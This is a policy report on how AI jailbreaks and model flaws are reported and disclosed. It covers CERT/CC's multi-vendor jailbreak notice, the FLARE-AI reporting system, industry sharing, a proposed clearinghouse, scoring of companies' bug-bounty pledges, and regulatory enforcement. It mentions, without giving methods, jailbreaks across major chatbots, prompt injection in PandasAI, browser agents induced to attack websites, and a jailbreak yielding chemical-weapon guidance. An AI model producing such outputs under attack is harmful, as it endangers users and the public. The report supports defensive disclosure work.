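CERT/CC has coordinated the disclosure of flaws in ordinary software since 1988. According to its *CVD Guide*, CERT/CC's original charter included helping experts communicate and serving as a central point for identifying and correcting vulnerabilities. It privately tells the affected companies about a flaw, arranges an embargo, and publishes a notice that covers all of them. CERT/CC doesn't make the products, so no single company can suppress a finding indefinitely, as AI Frontiers points out.

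The same institute at Carnegie Mellon also runs an AI Security Incident Response Team. The institute's researchers decided in the summer of 2023 that AI needed one, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team*. CERT/CC drew up a list of problems after studying internet-connected devices in 2014 and 2015, and wrote in *Common Challenges in Vulnerability Analysis and Response* that many of those problems also apply to AI.

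Lauren McIlvenny, who leads the AI team, told Carnegie Mellon University that people who report a flaw in one system don't usually check whether other companies' products have the same flaw. Her team and CERT/CC can check. They review the report together and, if they think it warrants action, arrange disclosure with the affected developers, vendors and companies that build on their models.

CERT/CC can also assign a flaw a number from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue, so that researchers, developers and customers can be sure they are discussing the same flaw. The number is most useful when customers can check which version of a program they run and install an update. The owner of the homework app can't do this with A's model, because A hosts it, makes any repairs and may not reveal when the version changes.

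Jailbreaks are also hard to catalogue as separate flaws. Ordinary software usually either has a given vulnerability or doesn't, but a model might give a dangerous answer 14% of the time before a repair and 2% afterwards. Longpre and colleagues add that outsiders may be unable to reproduce a flaw in a hosted product once the developer has dealt with it. It is also unclear whether a reworded jailbreak should get a new catalogue number. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (2024) similarly argued that the standard software process is particularly difficult to apply directly to machine learning.

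The catalogue works much better for flaws in the software around a model. For example, CERT/CC lists a flaw from early 2025 that let attackers use prompt injection to run their own code in PandasAI, a data analysis tool. Customers can check whether they have installed the tool, and its developers can change the code that runs the commands.

The other main bodies keep records or respond to attacks that have already happened:

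| Body | What it collects | What it could do about the researcher's jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS | Incidents in which someone attacked an AI system | Use it to improve knowledge of attacks and defences |
| AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) | AI failures, vulnerabilities and harms | Publish an entry under security, ethics or performance |
| AI Incident Database | Mainly incidents that have appeared in the news | Record the harm if someone uses the jailbreak and journalists report it |
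| CISA | Cybersecurity incidents, especially in government and critical infrastructure | Help coordinate the government's response if attackers use it |

Of these organisations, CERT/CC is the best place to take an unpublished jailbreak. Longpre and colleagues' survey found that ATLAS and CISA had processes for sharing reports with others, but AVID and the AI Incident Database did not. Both databases are public, so sending them the full method before the companies have fixed their models could expose it. AI researchers from outside software security may not know this, as the survey found that AI researchers were less aware of CERT/CC, CISA and MITRE than software security experts were.

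### Seven companies and one published reply

CERT/CC handled a case of this kind in spring 2025. David Kuzsmar and Jacob Liddle had each reported a jailbreak that worked on several companies' chatbots with almost no change in wording. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) lists eight affected products for Kuzsmar's jailbreak: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral AI. Liddle's affected the same products except Meta AI.

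CERT/CC notified Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI on 6 March, Meta on 18 March, and X on 8 April. It published the notice on 25 April, which gave the first five companies 50 days' warning and X only 17. Microsoft, which makes Copilot, is not on the list of companies notified. CERT/CC did not explain why, though it may have contacted Microsoft some other way.

CERT/CC published a statement from only one developer, DeepSeek. The company replied on 27 March that the model had hallucinated the supposedly confidential information in the example, so nothing had leaked. It called the finding a traditional jailbreak, not an "architectural-level vulnerability", and promised to keep improving the model's protections. CERT/CC recorded DeepSeek as "Not Affected" by the first jailbreak, even though the same notice lists it among the affected products. The label apparently reflects DeepSeek's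 view that a jailbreak is not a vulnerability, since the company did not deny that the jailbreak worked.

CERT/CC listed the status of the other six companies as unknown and said it had received no statement from them. It also wrote in the notice that various vendors had provided statements and changed their services to prevent the jailbreak. Some companies may have made changes without giving CERT/CC a statement to publish, but CERT/CC did not identify them or report any tests of the repairs. Readers can't tell from the notice whether a particular chatbot was safer in May than in March.

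CERT/CC also publishes its notices as files that security software can read automatically. This case has a CERT/CC reference number but no CVE number. The files use only two statuses, "known affected" and "known not affected", so the six companies whose status was unknown are missing from this file's product list. The list contains only DeepSeek, marked as not affected. A program that relied on the file would treat the jailbreaks as affecting no one.

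The process did warn seven companies and produce a public notice in under two months. CERT/CC judged the jailbreaks to be of low severity on their own, which may partly explain the companies' silence, but it also thought they were more dangerous because they affected so many systems. A single case can't show how the same companies would respond to a jailbreak that revealed how to make a biological weapon.

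An earlier CERT/CC notice, *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025), covered a jailbreak of one company's product. It was simpler to coordinate because CERT/CC didn't have to reconcile several companies' timetables. But a jailbreak reported in one product may also work in others, so a notice about a single product can falsely reassure customers of its rivals.

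Researchers sometimes get better results without a coordinating body. *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly* (Knight, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the security company LayerX disclosed an attack on several AI web browsers, including OpenAI's Atlas and Perplexity's Comet. LayerX said the companies had fixed the problem. The attack could make a browser try to hack a website, so it may have been easier to treat as an ordinary security problem than a chatbot's dangerous answer would be.

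### How FLARE-AI routes a report

FLARE-AI, the reporting system released in July 2026, is meant to save the researcher from filling in all those forms. She would describe the jailbreak once and select the three models and the homework app as affected systems. FLARE-AI would turn her answers into a file in JSON-LD, a format that labels each piece of information so that other organisations' software can interpret it. The system can also convert the report into the format CERT/CC uses.

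FLARE-AI then uses the affected systems and the type of flaw to suggest recipients. For this jailbreak, it might select developers A, B and C, CERT/CC and an incident database. The researcher can change the selection before sending the report, or download the report and send it herself. The full system would deliver reports to organisations that have connected to it, through an API or an official email address.

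The suggestions depend on what the researcher knows. If she has tested and selected only A's model, FLARE-AI has no direct way to detect that B and C are also affected. Academic researchers who tried an early version were unsure whether to select every affected model separately. A report to CERT/CC could make up for an incomplete selection, because its staff can look for the same flaw in other products, which McIlvenny called "cross-platform examination".

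Longpre and colleagues designed the system to work without storing reports centrally, partly because a collection of unrepaired flaws would attract thieves. But a system that keeps no reports can't detect that two people have reported the same jailbreak, remind a developer that hasn't replied, or publish how long repairs take. The paper's technical appendix describes functions that would let organisations search past reports and export them in bulk, which would require someone to store the reports. The team may intend the recipients to do that, but doesn't explain how these functions fit with a system that stores nothing.

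Sending a report to more recipients also increases the risk of a leak. Suppose each organisation has a 2% chance of leaking the jailbreak before the companies repair their models. The chance of at least one leak is about 8% if four organisations receive it and about 22% if twelve do. FLARE-AI's design sensibly sends the full technical details to developers and only the information that is safe to publish to incident databases. The researcher's choice of recipients still matters, because anyone who receives the working prompt could leak it.

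It isn't entirely clear who has agreed to receive reports. Longpre and colleagues developed FLARE-AI with CERT/CC, MITRE, the AI Incident Database, Hugging Face, the OECD, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and wrote that several of these organisations had committed to connecting to it. But an organisation that helped design the system hasn't necessarily agreed to act on its reports. Carnegie Mellon University confirms that FLARE-AI connects to VINCE, CERT/CC's platform for handling vulnerabilities. At the release, Zhu and colleagues wrote that a few organisations had agreed to receive reports directly, but did not name them. For all other recipients, the demo produced a list of suggestions and a file to download, so researchers would still have to deliver most reports themselves.

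The published evidence of the system's use comes from trials of prototypes in 2025. In July 2026, Zhu and colleagues invited people to submit their "first test report", but the system's developers do not appear to have published how many reports it has delivered since then or whether any led to a fix.

If FLARE-AI becomes popular, it may produce more reports than recipients can handle. Rumman Chowdhury, who founded Humane Intelligence, told Knight that reporting schemes can receive large numbers of issues, many of them minor, and that they need the backing of credible organisations. Security researchers who tried the prototypes said people could submit many reports that differ only in a few words, and suggested comparing the reports' meaning to find duplicates. Each recipient could do that for its own reports, but checking across recipients would again require someone to keep a central collection.

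### Sharing through the Frontier Model Forum

Developers can also warn each other directly. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has arranged an information-sharing agreement among members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe in AI Frontiers. This arrangement resembles the forum in the second White House commitment.

The agreement could be the fastest way to protect rivals once a developer has confirmed a jailbreak. If A has reproduced it and knows which defence works, A's safety team could give both the prompt and the defence to B and C the same day. A small group of companies that already handle dangerous material should also be able to keep the method secret more easily than a long list of public bodies. The companies could exchange individual findings without building a central collection.

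But the same companies would decide what to share. Company A may hesitate to tell competitors about a serious flaw in its newest product, particularly if the report would reveal how its filters work. The researcher would also have to trust Company A to pass on her findings, because the agreement is between companies. Members pay for the Forum, so it has little independence from the developers an outsider might want it to question.

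Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the companies to use the agreement more and to publish how much they use it. Without those figures, nobody outside the Forum can tell whether members exchange hundreds of jailbreaks a month or hardly any. The homework app's owner probably wouldn't hear about a flaw, and a developer outside the Forum might not either. Even developers that sponsor the same project don't automatically share information, as the data-sharing rules of Gray Swan's contest showed.

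A similar exchange may soon cover AI agents. In August 2026 an alliance of companies including Nvidia, Cisco and Hugging Face proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). Organisations could use it to report security incidents, misbehaviour by agents and near misses confidentially. The alliance would analyse each report and notify others. The proposal was still open for comment, and its focus on incidents makes it a less obvious place to report jailbreaks found in testing.

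### An independent clearinghouse

Barton-Cooper and Gleave go further and propose an independent organisation that would receive reports all year. It would verify the identity of people who submit jailbreaks, grade all jailbreaks by a single standard, and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. After a limited embargo, it would help the researchers publish and pay them a bounty funded by the developers. It would also publish figures on how many jailbreaks people find in each model, how severe they are and how long repairs take.

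With a clearinghouse, the researcher would send one report instead of notifying four companies, and no company could dismiss the jailbreak by ruling it out of scope or giving it an unusually low grade. The clearinghouse could also test participating developers' models with their permission, and so find that B and C were affected even if she had tried only A's. It would still need a way to reach the homework app, perhaps by requiring A to warn its business customers.

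Verification and grading could delay the warning to developers. If the clearinghouse waits for an outside chemist to confirm that an answer is dangerous, the jailbreak remains usable in the meantime. The clearinghouse could avoid most of this delay by notifying developers as soon as it reproduces the jailbreak and settling the grade later. But it couldn't force a slow company to fix its model. The end of the embargo would put pressure on that company, but publishing the full prompt while any model remained vulnerable would endanger that model's users. A public notice that leaves out the method could apply some of the same pressure more safely.

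The proposed funding creates a conflict of interest, because developers would fund the bounties of an organisation that grades their flaws. A developer that disliked the grades could threaten to withdraw its funding. Fixed contributions over several years would weaken that threat, as would a rule that no single company can provide much of the budget. CERT/CC is instead sponsored by CISA, so it depends less on the companies it deals with but more on the federal government, which may have its own interests in how and when the public learns about a flaw.

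The most serious danger is that a central store of attacks could be stolen. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that the clearinghouse could host shared datasets for training developers' filters. These datasets would be useful because they contain jailbreaks that work or recently worked. A thief who copied them could get methods that work on nearly all the leading models, whereas someone who broke into a single developer's inbox might learn how to attack only that company's models. According to Knight, a House bill introduced in June 2026 would require the National Institute of Standards and Technology to maintain a central database of AI flaws. That database could have the same problem.

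The clearinghouse could delete each prompt once every developer had issued a fix, but fixes are often partial, and old jailbreaks are useful for testing new models. It could instead keep only the grade, the dates and a general description, and leave the working prompts with the developers. It would then have much less worth stealing and could still publish its figures. But it would have to rely on the developers to report whether their fixes worked, unless the original researcher kept the prompt and was willing to test it again.

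## Whether the companies kept the promise

No official body monitored whether the sixteen signatories kept the fourth commitment, so outsiders had to design their own tests. They reached very different conclusions, partly because they tested different things.

A company's reporting programme may cover only leaks and break-ins, not the model's behaviour. Its staff may ignore reports, or answer them without fixing the flaw. The commitment's wording deals mainly with whether a programme exists. Most of the evidence does too, because that is the easiest thing to check from outside.

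### Test reports in February 2024

The earliest evaluation was by Adam Jones, writing in a personal capacity. He read the companies' published procedures and, unlike the other main evaluators, submitted test reports to see whether the procedures worked. He looked at channels for both security vulnerabilities and model flaws, and considered the UK's requests as well as the White House commitments. Apple had not yet signed the commitments, and he scored Google DeepMind separately from Google. Wang and colleagues later listed his work among earlier assessments of AI companies.

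| Jones's score out of 20 | Companies |
|---|---|
| 20 | Google, Nvidia |
| 18 | Google DeepMind, Microsoft |
| 16 | Inflection |
| 14 | Meta |
| 13 | Anthropic |
| 12 | Cohere, OpenAI |
| 9 | Salesforce |
| 6 | Adobe, Amazon |
| 5 | IBM, Palantir |
| 4 | Scale AI |
| 1 | Stability AI |

The average score is about 11. Jones calculated that a company could get 17 points by listing a contact email address and responding to queries, but only Google, Nvidia and Microsoft scored higher. He found every company's press contact within minutes, and each was a simple email address, so the companies evidently knew how to make themselves reachable.

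Companies did much better on security vulnerabilities than on model flaws, and those that handled both through one procedure scored higher. Jones suggested that the security procedures might have been tested more, or that companies might take them more seriously.

His scores barely measure rewards. If an email address and a reply are worth 17 points, at most three of the 20 could depend on whether the company pays anyone. The scores also cover only one month and rely on test reports. A company might answer a polite test report quickly but argue for weeks about a real report of a serious jailbreak.

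### The first anniversary

In July 2024, a year after the first seven companies signed, Melissa Heikkilä of *MIT Technology Review* asked them how they had addressed each commitment. All except Inflection told her, and outside researchers commented on the answers. According to Wang and colleagues, she found evidence of investment in safety research and of technical work such as red-teaming and watermarking (marking AI-generated content so that people can identify it), but less evidence of progress on outside reporting.

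This method depends on what companies choose to disclose, and Wang and colleagues describe the replies as brief. But outsiders had few alternatives. The Brennan Center (2025), a policy institute at New York University, also had to write to companies. In December 2024 it asked Amazon for a statement on the company's progress, for a report planned for February 2025.

Transformer's article *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* drew on the work of Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assessed developers' safety efforts for the website AI Lab Watch. The article criticized OpenAI for excluding problems with its models from its bug bounty. It reported that Google, Microsoft and Meta technically met the commitment, although their bounties left out important problems such as jailbreaks.

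Stein-Perlman thought the commitment was so vague that "even a bug bounty that excludes many issues with models arguably complies". The commitment's loose wording on existing bounties fits that reading. By the same reasoning, OpenAI probably complied too, since its bounty covered the software around ChatGPT. The criticism of OpenAI makes more sense as a complaint that it ignored the promise's purpose, which was to find weaknesses that remain after a company's own testing.

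Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital policy group, told Transformer that companies had assembled "the trappings" of responsible development "without a lot of the follow-through". He also said that poor transparency made compliance hard to track. (The article's author disclosed that their partner worked at Google DeepMind.)

### Sixteen companies and thirty indicators

Wang and colleagues produced the most systematic evaluation in 2025. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and applied each to all sixteen companies. They used only information that the companies had published themselves by 31 December 2024. They read the companies' main policies and technical documents, then used the AI search service Perplexity to look for anything they had missed.

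Wang and colleagues gave a score of one if they found enough public evidence that a company had kept a promise, and zero if they didn't. A company could therefore keep a promise privately and still score zero. This is a serious limitation for commitments such as guarding model weights, because companies have good reason to keep their methods secret. It matters less for bounties because, as Wang and colleagues point out, a company that wants outsiders to report flaws has an incentive to publicize the reward.

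Two of the researchers scored every pair independently and agreed on 363 of the 480, or 75.6%. The whole team then discussed the other 117. The paper calls this substantial agreement, but two people who guessed would also agree about half the time. If each scorer awarded about 53% of the points, which is close to the final share, the agreement beyond chance would be

$$\frac{0.756-0.502}{1-0.502}\approx 0.51$$

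on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The Edinburgh researchers who studied AI vendors' disclosure policies reached 0.816 on that kind of scale. Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on the commitments' ambiguous wording, which is plausible, since the two scorers often had to decide what a company had promised before they could decide whether it had done it.

The fourth commitment had two indicators. The first required a company to set up a bounty, contest or prize that rewarded outsiders for disclosing model vulnerabilities and safety issues. The programme had to cover the company's flagship model or system, and the company had to publish enough for people to understand what the programme did and how to take part. A company-wide bounty did not count. The second indicator was easier to meet and required a company to expand an existing bounty to include AI systems, for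 example by adding parts of its flagship model or new categories of vulnerability.

| Company | New bounty, contest or prize | AI added to existing bounty | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | An invitation-only bounty for model safety, later expanded to universal jailbreaks |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | A new AI bounty, and a Copilot bounty under existing terms |
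| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | A bounty launched in 2023 |
| Adobe | No | Yes | A bounty expanded to its Firefly image generator |
| Amazon | No | Yes | A vulnerability programme that includes generative AI |
| Google | No | Yes | Rewards for attacks specific to generative AI |
| Meta | No | Yes | A privacy and security bounty that includes its language models |
| Inflection | Yes | No | A closed pilot, with no earlier bounty to expand |
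| Cohere | No | No | An invitation-only bounty with too little public information |
| Salesforce | No | No | A bounty that doesn't specify whether it covers AI systems |
| Apple | No | No | A bounty expanded to its cloud computing system, but not to AI |
| Scale AI | No | No | A prize pool for an AI exam, not for reporting weaknesses |
| IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Stability AI | No | No | No relevant evidence |

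Each indicator is worth half the score. Three companies get 100%, five get 50% and eight get nothing, so the average is

$$\frac{3\times 100+5\times 50+8\times 0}{16}=34.4\%$$

Only the commitment on guarding model weights had a lower average. The 34.4% can't be read as the share of the promise that companies kept, because the commitment joins its two options with "or" while full marks required both. Google expanded an existing bounty, which the commitment allowed, and got only half marks. Inflection had no existing bounty to expand, so it could not sensibly have got full marks. If either option is enough, eight of the sixteen companies kept the commitment, and there is no public evidence that the other eight did.

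### How much the score depends on the rules

How contests are treated makes an even bigger difference. The fourth commitment explicitly allows them, and several signatories had supplied models for the prize contest at DEF CON in August 2023. Wang and colleagues credited Cohere, Google, Meta, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI for the event under the first commitment, on red-teaming. They did not count it towards the fourth because their criteria required a company to establish a contest itself, and three nonprofits had organised this one. That reading is reasonable, but a more generous scorer could argue that a company rewards outsiders when it supplies its model to a contest with prizes, even if somebody else runs it.

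OpenAI's full marks are harder to defend. Wang and colleagues awarded both points from the same 2023 source, writing that the company had expanded its bounty to include model issues. Transformer reported in 2024 that it had not, which fits the bounty's original rules. The scorers may have counted OpenAI's separate, unpaid form for reporting model problems. The first point, at least, looks like a mistake under their own criteria.

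Inflection got a point for a closed pilot, while Cohere got none for its invitation-only bounty because there was too little public information about it. What each company published may justify the different scores, but an ordinary researcher couldn't have joined either programme without an invitation.

The table gives the average under several other rules.

| Rule | Average |
|---|---|
| As published | 34.4% |
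| OpenAI loses one point | 31.3% |
| OpenAI loses both points | 28.1% |
| Supplying a model or platform for the DEF CON contest counts as a contest | 53.1% |
| Either option earns full marks | 50% |
| Either option earns full marks, and DEF CON counts | 75% |

None of these changes involves new information about what a company did. The average is therefore a poor summary, and the reasons given for each company's score are much more useful. For six of the eight companies that scored no points, the researchers' evidence includes nothing resembling a reward for reporting flaws in the company's own AI systems. The exceptions are Cohere, whose bounty may have covered such flaws, and Salesforce, which claimed credit for its bounty without specifying whether it covered AI systems.

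The overall average for all eight commitments also varies between versions of Wang and colleagues' paper. It is 52% in the full version's abstract and the conference listing, but 54% in the abstract published in the proceedings. The main text gives 53.3%, weighting each of the 30 indicators equally, while a table gives 49%, weighting each of the eight commitments equally. The differences between the abstracts may reflect revised scores, but they do not affect the 34.4% for the fourth commitment.

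### Full marks and zero for the same company

Jones gave Nvidia 20 out of 20 because its contact point for model vulnerabilities was exceptionally clear and easy to use. Wang and colleagues gave it 0% because they found no documented bounty. Both scores can be correct, since a researcher who found a flaw in an Nvidia model in 2024 could apparently report it easily and get an answer, but had no published offer of a reward.

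The fourth commitment is about rewards, so by its wording Nvidia did worse than Inflection, which had an invitation-only bounty. But Nvidia was the better company for a researcher who had a flaw to report and no invitation. The White House could have avoided this result by asking first for a public reporting channel and second for a reward.

Google's scores differ for another reason. Jones gave it full marks and noted that it offered rewards for model vulnerabilities. Wang and colleagues gave it half marks because it had added categories to an old bounty instead of creating a new one. Microsoft got full marks partly for a new Copilot bounty that follows the terms of its existing programmes. A researcher would hardly notice the difference between the two companies' approaches.

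Google opened a separate AI bounty in October 2025, after Wang and colleagues had stopped collecting evidence. Under their criteria, Google might now get full marks instead of half, even though the new programme covers and excludes much the same flaws as the old one.

The two evaluations partly agree. Companies that scored 100% in Wang and colleagues' evaluation averaged about 14 points in Jones's, those that scored 50% averaged about 12, and those that scored 0% averaged 8 (leaving out Apple and counting Google once). Companies that take outside reports seriously probably tend to do several things well. But OpenAI got only 12 points from Jones, and Adobe and Amazon got six each, even though their bounties included AI. Publishing a bounty evidently didn't guarantee that a reporter would find the channel easy to use.

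### The record since 2024

Nobody appears to have repeated either evaluation for all sixteen companies, so later evidence mostly covers the largest developers. It shows some improvement. OpenAI's bounty excluded model issues in 2024, but the company now pays for some biology jailbreaks and for attacks that make its agents act against users. These additions could not have raised OpenAI's score because it already had full marks.

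Apple and Nvidia also made progress, at least in their written policies. Piao and colleagues counted both among the vendors that had added AI products or types of flaw to an existing disclosure policy. But a company can mention AI in its policy without paying for reports, so this doesn't establish that either company now meets the fourth commitment.

In summer 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has graded developers' safety practices since 2024, published a new edition of its Safety Index. A panel of outside experts assigns the grades. According to AI Frontiers, the index examined each company's approach to responsible disclosure and bug bounties, and gave these grades for risk assessment:

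| Developer | Grade | Signed the White House commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | Yes, as Google |
| OpenAI | C+ | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | Yes |
| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | D- | No |

In AI Frontiers, a C+ corresponds to "uneven validity or elicitation" and "little external input". Validity and elicitation concern how well a company's tests measure what its models can do, so the grade covers much more than outside reporting. A company could get a better grade by improving its own dangerous-capability tests, without changing its bounty. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic also received the same grade even though Google's bounty excludes jailbreaks and the other two companies pay for some.

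Barton-Cooper and Gleave concluded in AI Frontiers in August 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Both companies had signed the White House commitments in July 2023, but Google, Meta and Microsoft had too, so signing did not guarantee that a company would offer such a route.

### An unanswered report to xAI

The clearest published example of a report that got no substantive reply involves xAI, which never made the promise. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed the company's safety address about the universal jailbreak that had produced guidance on a chemical weapon. According to AI Frontiers, he had received only an automated response when its article appeared ten months later.

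Someone at xAI may have read the email and acted on it without replying. One unanswered report also can't establish how often the company replies, since a company that answers 80% of reports still leaves some unanswered. But a company that sorts its reports by danger should have put this one near the top, so the lack of a reply is more worrying than it would be for a complaint about a wrong date.

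xAI did not sign the White House commitments, so it didn't break them. It did sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, which Wang and colleagues describe as covering risk management, accountability and transparency. The case is mainly useful as a warning about paper evaluations. A scorer who read xAI's policy would have found a bounty, a separate route for model flaws and an address, and could reasonably have given the company credit for all three.

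### Replies and fixes

Jones's tests are still the broadest evidence on whether signatories answer reports, though they are more than two years old. Later evidence consists of individual cases. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write in AI Frontiers that they have had to contact people they know on the relevant teams to get attention for their findings. Most researchers don't have such contacts. When CERT/CC told seven companies about two shared jailbreaks in 2025, it published a statement from only one, DeepSeek, which is not a signatory. Some of the others may have replied privately.

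These cases probably make companies look worse than they are. A researcher who gets a quick, helpful answer has little reason to write an article about it, and a confidentiality agreement may prevent her from writing one. A fairer test would be to send the same reports to every company from several people, some with well-known employers and some without, and record how long each company took to reply. The reports would need to describe real flaws, or the test would only measure how well companies handle made-up ones.

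There is even less evidence about whether companies fixed the flaws reported to them. The most useful published figure is still from Google, which said that about one in six reports in the first year of its AI rewards programme led to a product change, but that programme excluded jailbreaks. The fixes OpenAI has described followed reports from the UK AI Security Institute, not from its bounties. Nobody won Anthropic's 2024 challenge, so it produced no winning entry to fix.

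Wang and colleagues did not score whether companies replied to reports or fixed the flaws, and the White House had not asked companies to do either. A signatory could therefore score 100% on the fourth commitment without answering a single report. Under their criteria, a company's documents can show at most that it has a programme and, if the scorers read the programme's rules carefully, that it covers model flaws.

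The companies could supply the missing evidence without revealing any attack. They could publish how many reports of model flaws they received, what share they confirmed, how long they typically took to reply and how many reports led to a change. Wang and colleagues recommend similar reporting for commitments in general, such as a public account, six months after signing, of what each company did to meet each promise. They praise a page on which Anthropic listed its commitments beside the actions it had taken, and think other developers could do the same. Such a page makes the evidence easier to find, but Anthropic chooses what to include.

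### Whether the pledge changed anything

Google has given the most direct evidence that the pledge had an effect. In 2023, within months of signing, it expanded its bug bounty to cover generative AI and described the expansion as "part of our effort to implement the voluntary AI commitments", in Dark Reading's *Establishing reward criteria for reporting bugs in AI products*. However, Google had an interest in appearing to keep its word, and it might have expanded the bounty anyway.

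Anthropic has made a weaker connection between the commitments and its own work. Its *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* says that the commitments had highlighted the importance of responsible disclosure, and that Anthropic was piloting a process in which AI developers would tell each other about significant risks and how to reduce them. This process relates more to the second commitment, on sharing information, than to rewarding outsiders. Anthropic also described its 2024 jailbreak challenge as in line with the commitments, but it may have planned the challenge for other reasons.

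The pledge can't explain programmes that existed before it. OpenAI opened its bounty programme in April 2023, three months before it signed, yet Wang and colleagues appear to have given it full marks for that programme. Plans for the DEF CON contest also came before the pledge, although the same administration backed both.

The companies were also under pressure from two governments at once. The evidence that earned Microsoft a point for a new AI bounty comes from an update it prepared for the UK's AI Safety Summit. Inflection's evidence comes from a safety policy that it also sent to the UK Government. Either company might have started its programme because of the White House, because of the British request, or because it expected users to attack its products. These reasons can't be separated using the documents.

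The scores for the three groups of signatories suggest that companies' existing habits mattered more than signing. All seven of the July 2023 signatories got at least one point on the fourth commitment, and they averaged 71%. Of the eight companies that signed in September, only Adobe got a point, so the group averaged 6%. Apple, which signed last, got none. The two-month difference between the July and September signings is unlikely to explain the gap, because the September group had more than 15 months to act before Wang and colleagues stopped collecting evidence.

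Wang and colleagues found a similar gap across all eight commitments, and suggested that the July group's business practices fitted the commitments better. That seems right, because the July group included companies with popular chatbots and large security teams, which had more reason to want outside reports and more staff to deal with them. Palantir and Scale AI mostly offered other kinds of product. But Cohere, IBM, Nvidia and Stability AI all developed models, and none of them had published enough evidence to earn a point by the end of 2024. If the pledge alone had strongly influenced companies, at least some of these four should have announced a bounty that covered their models.

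More specific pressure seems to have worked faster than the 2023 pledge. AI Frontiers attributes Anthropic's open channel for reporting cyberattack jailbreaks to the US government's action over Claude Fable 5 in 2026. The pledge had covered all of Anthropic's later frontier models for three years without leading to one.

The pledge probably encouraged a few companies, most clearly Google, to expand programmes they were already well placed to run, and had little visible effect on the rest. This judgement is based on timing and the companies' own statements, because nobody has compared the signatories with similar companies that didn't sign. A researcher could start with Piao and colleagues' dated record of policy changes at 264 vendors, and check whether signatories began to mention AI flaws sooner after July 2023 than non-signatories of similar size with similar products. The comparison would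 still be difficult, because the White House had chosen many of the most prominent companies in the industry, leaving few similar ones.

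## Enforcement, and the laws that followed

The White House set no penalty for ignoring the fourth commitment. Wang and colleagues point out that under such arrangements a company can claim to take part without changing anything, and its public promise may still give the impression that it is acting. The main sanction was bad publicity, which depended on somebody checking whether companies had kept their promises. The most thorough check appeared two years after the first companies signed.

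In principle, a company that broke its commitments could also face a claim under consumer-protection law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against businesses that deceive consumers, and the states have similar laws.

### The deception argument

Four days after the first signing, a law firm's blog post, Kelley Drye's *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just Voluntary*, argued that the FTC could enforce the pledge. The argument has four steps:

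1. The companies made the promise in public. Senior officials affirmed it at the White House, and Microsoft, Google and OpenAI also wrote about it on their own websites.
2. A promise to follow voluntary principles can count as a claim to consumers. The FTC has brought many cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow the Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield programmes, which governed transfers of Europeans' data to the United States.
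3. The FTC looks at the overall impression a statement makes on a reasonable consumer, including what it implies, so vague drafting is not a complete defence.
4. If the company then fails to do what it led people to expect, the statement was deceptive.

The FTC has since taken a similar position on promises about customers' data. It told companies that sell access to models to keep their commitments to customers "regardless of how or where the commitment was made", according to MediaPost's *FTC Warns AI Companies To Keep Privacy Promises*.

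The argument for FTC enforcement is weaker for the fourth commitment than for some of the others. Kelley Drye's examples of promises the FTC could already act on included testing for listed risks and telling users about a system's limitations, but did not include paying outsiders to report flaws. A company accused of having no bounty program could reply that it had once run a contest, or that none of its models was powerful enough for the commitment to apply.

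The FTC would also have to show that the promise was material, meaning likely to affect consumers' decisions. People might well choose a chatbot because its maker says it is safe, but far fewer would choose one because its maker pays people who report jailbreaks. The FTC could argue that the bounty was part of a broader claim about safety, but would then need to show that this claim was misleading.

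Kelley Drye concedes that most of the FTC's privacy cases ended in settlements, so they offer limited guidance on what a court would decide. The likely penalty is also small. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement unless it has broken a specific rule or an earlier order, and a Supreme Court decision in 2021 removed the agency's main way of winning refunds in court. The FTC could order a company to stop falsely claiming to offer a bounty, but the company could comply by deleting a web page, because deception law doesn't require it to offer one.

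A researcher would have a stronger complaint against a company that published detailed bounty rules, accepted her report and then refused to pay. The rules are a specific offer to a specific group, so a court would have much less to interpret.

### What regulators have done

No authority appears to have applied the deception argument to the White House commitments. But in the second half of 2026, regulators began examining what AI companies had told the public about safety.

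On 30 September, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies, in a probe it had opened that summer (CBS News, *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*). It did not say whether it had found any violations (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). A senior official told ABC News that the agency was looking into allegations of unfair or deceptive acts (ABC News, 2026, *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI*). In October, the FTC subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for documents on security incidents and safeguards, and for some of their marketing materials (Engadget, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*).

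The Trump administration wants the FTC to avoid legal theories that could hold back AI. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes this policy as preserving the agency's power over deceptive commercial practices, so a deception case is still possible.

States have gone further and sued. Florida's case against OpenAI, filed in June 2026, is the closest to an attempt to enforce a voluntary AI pledge. According to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*, the complaint says that in 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power over four years to a team working on controlling very advanced AI. Florida alleges that the team got 1% to 2%. A court can compare the promised figure with OpenAI's records, but the fourth White House commitment has no number or deadline to check.

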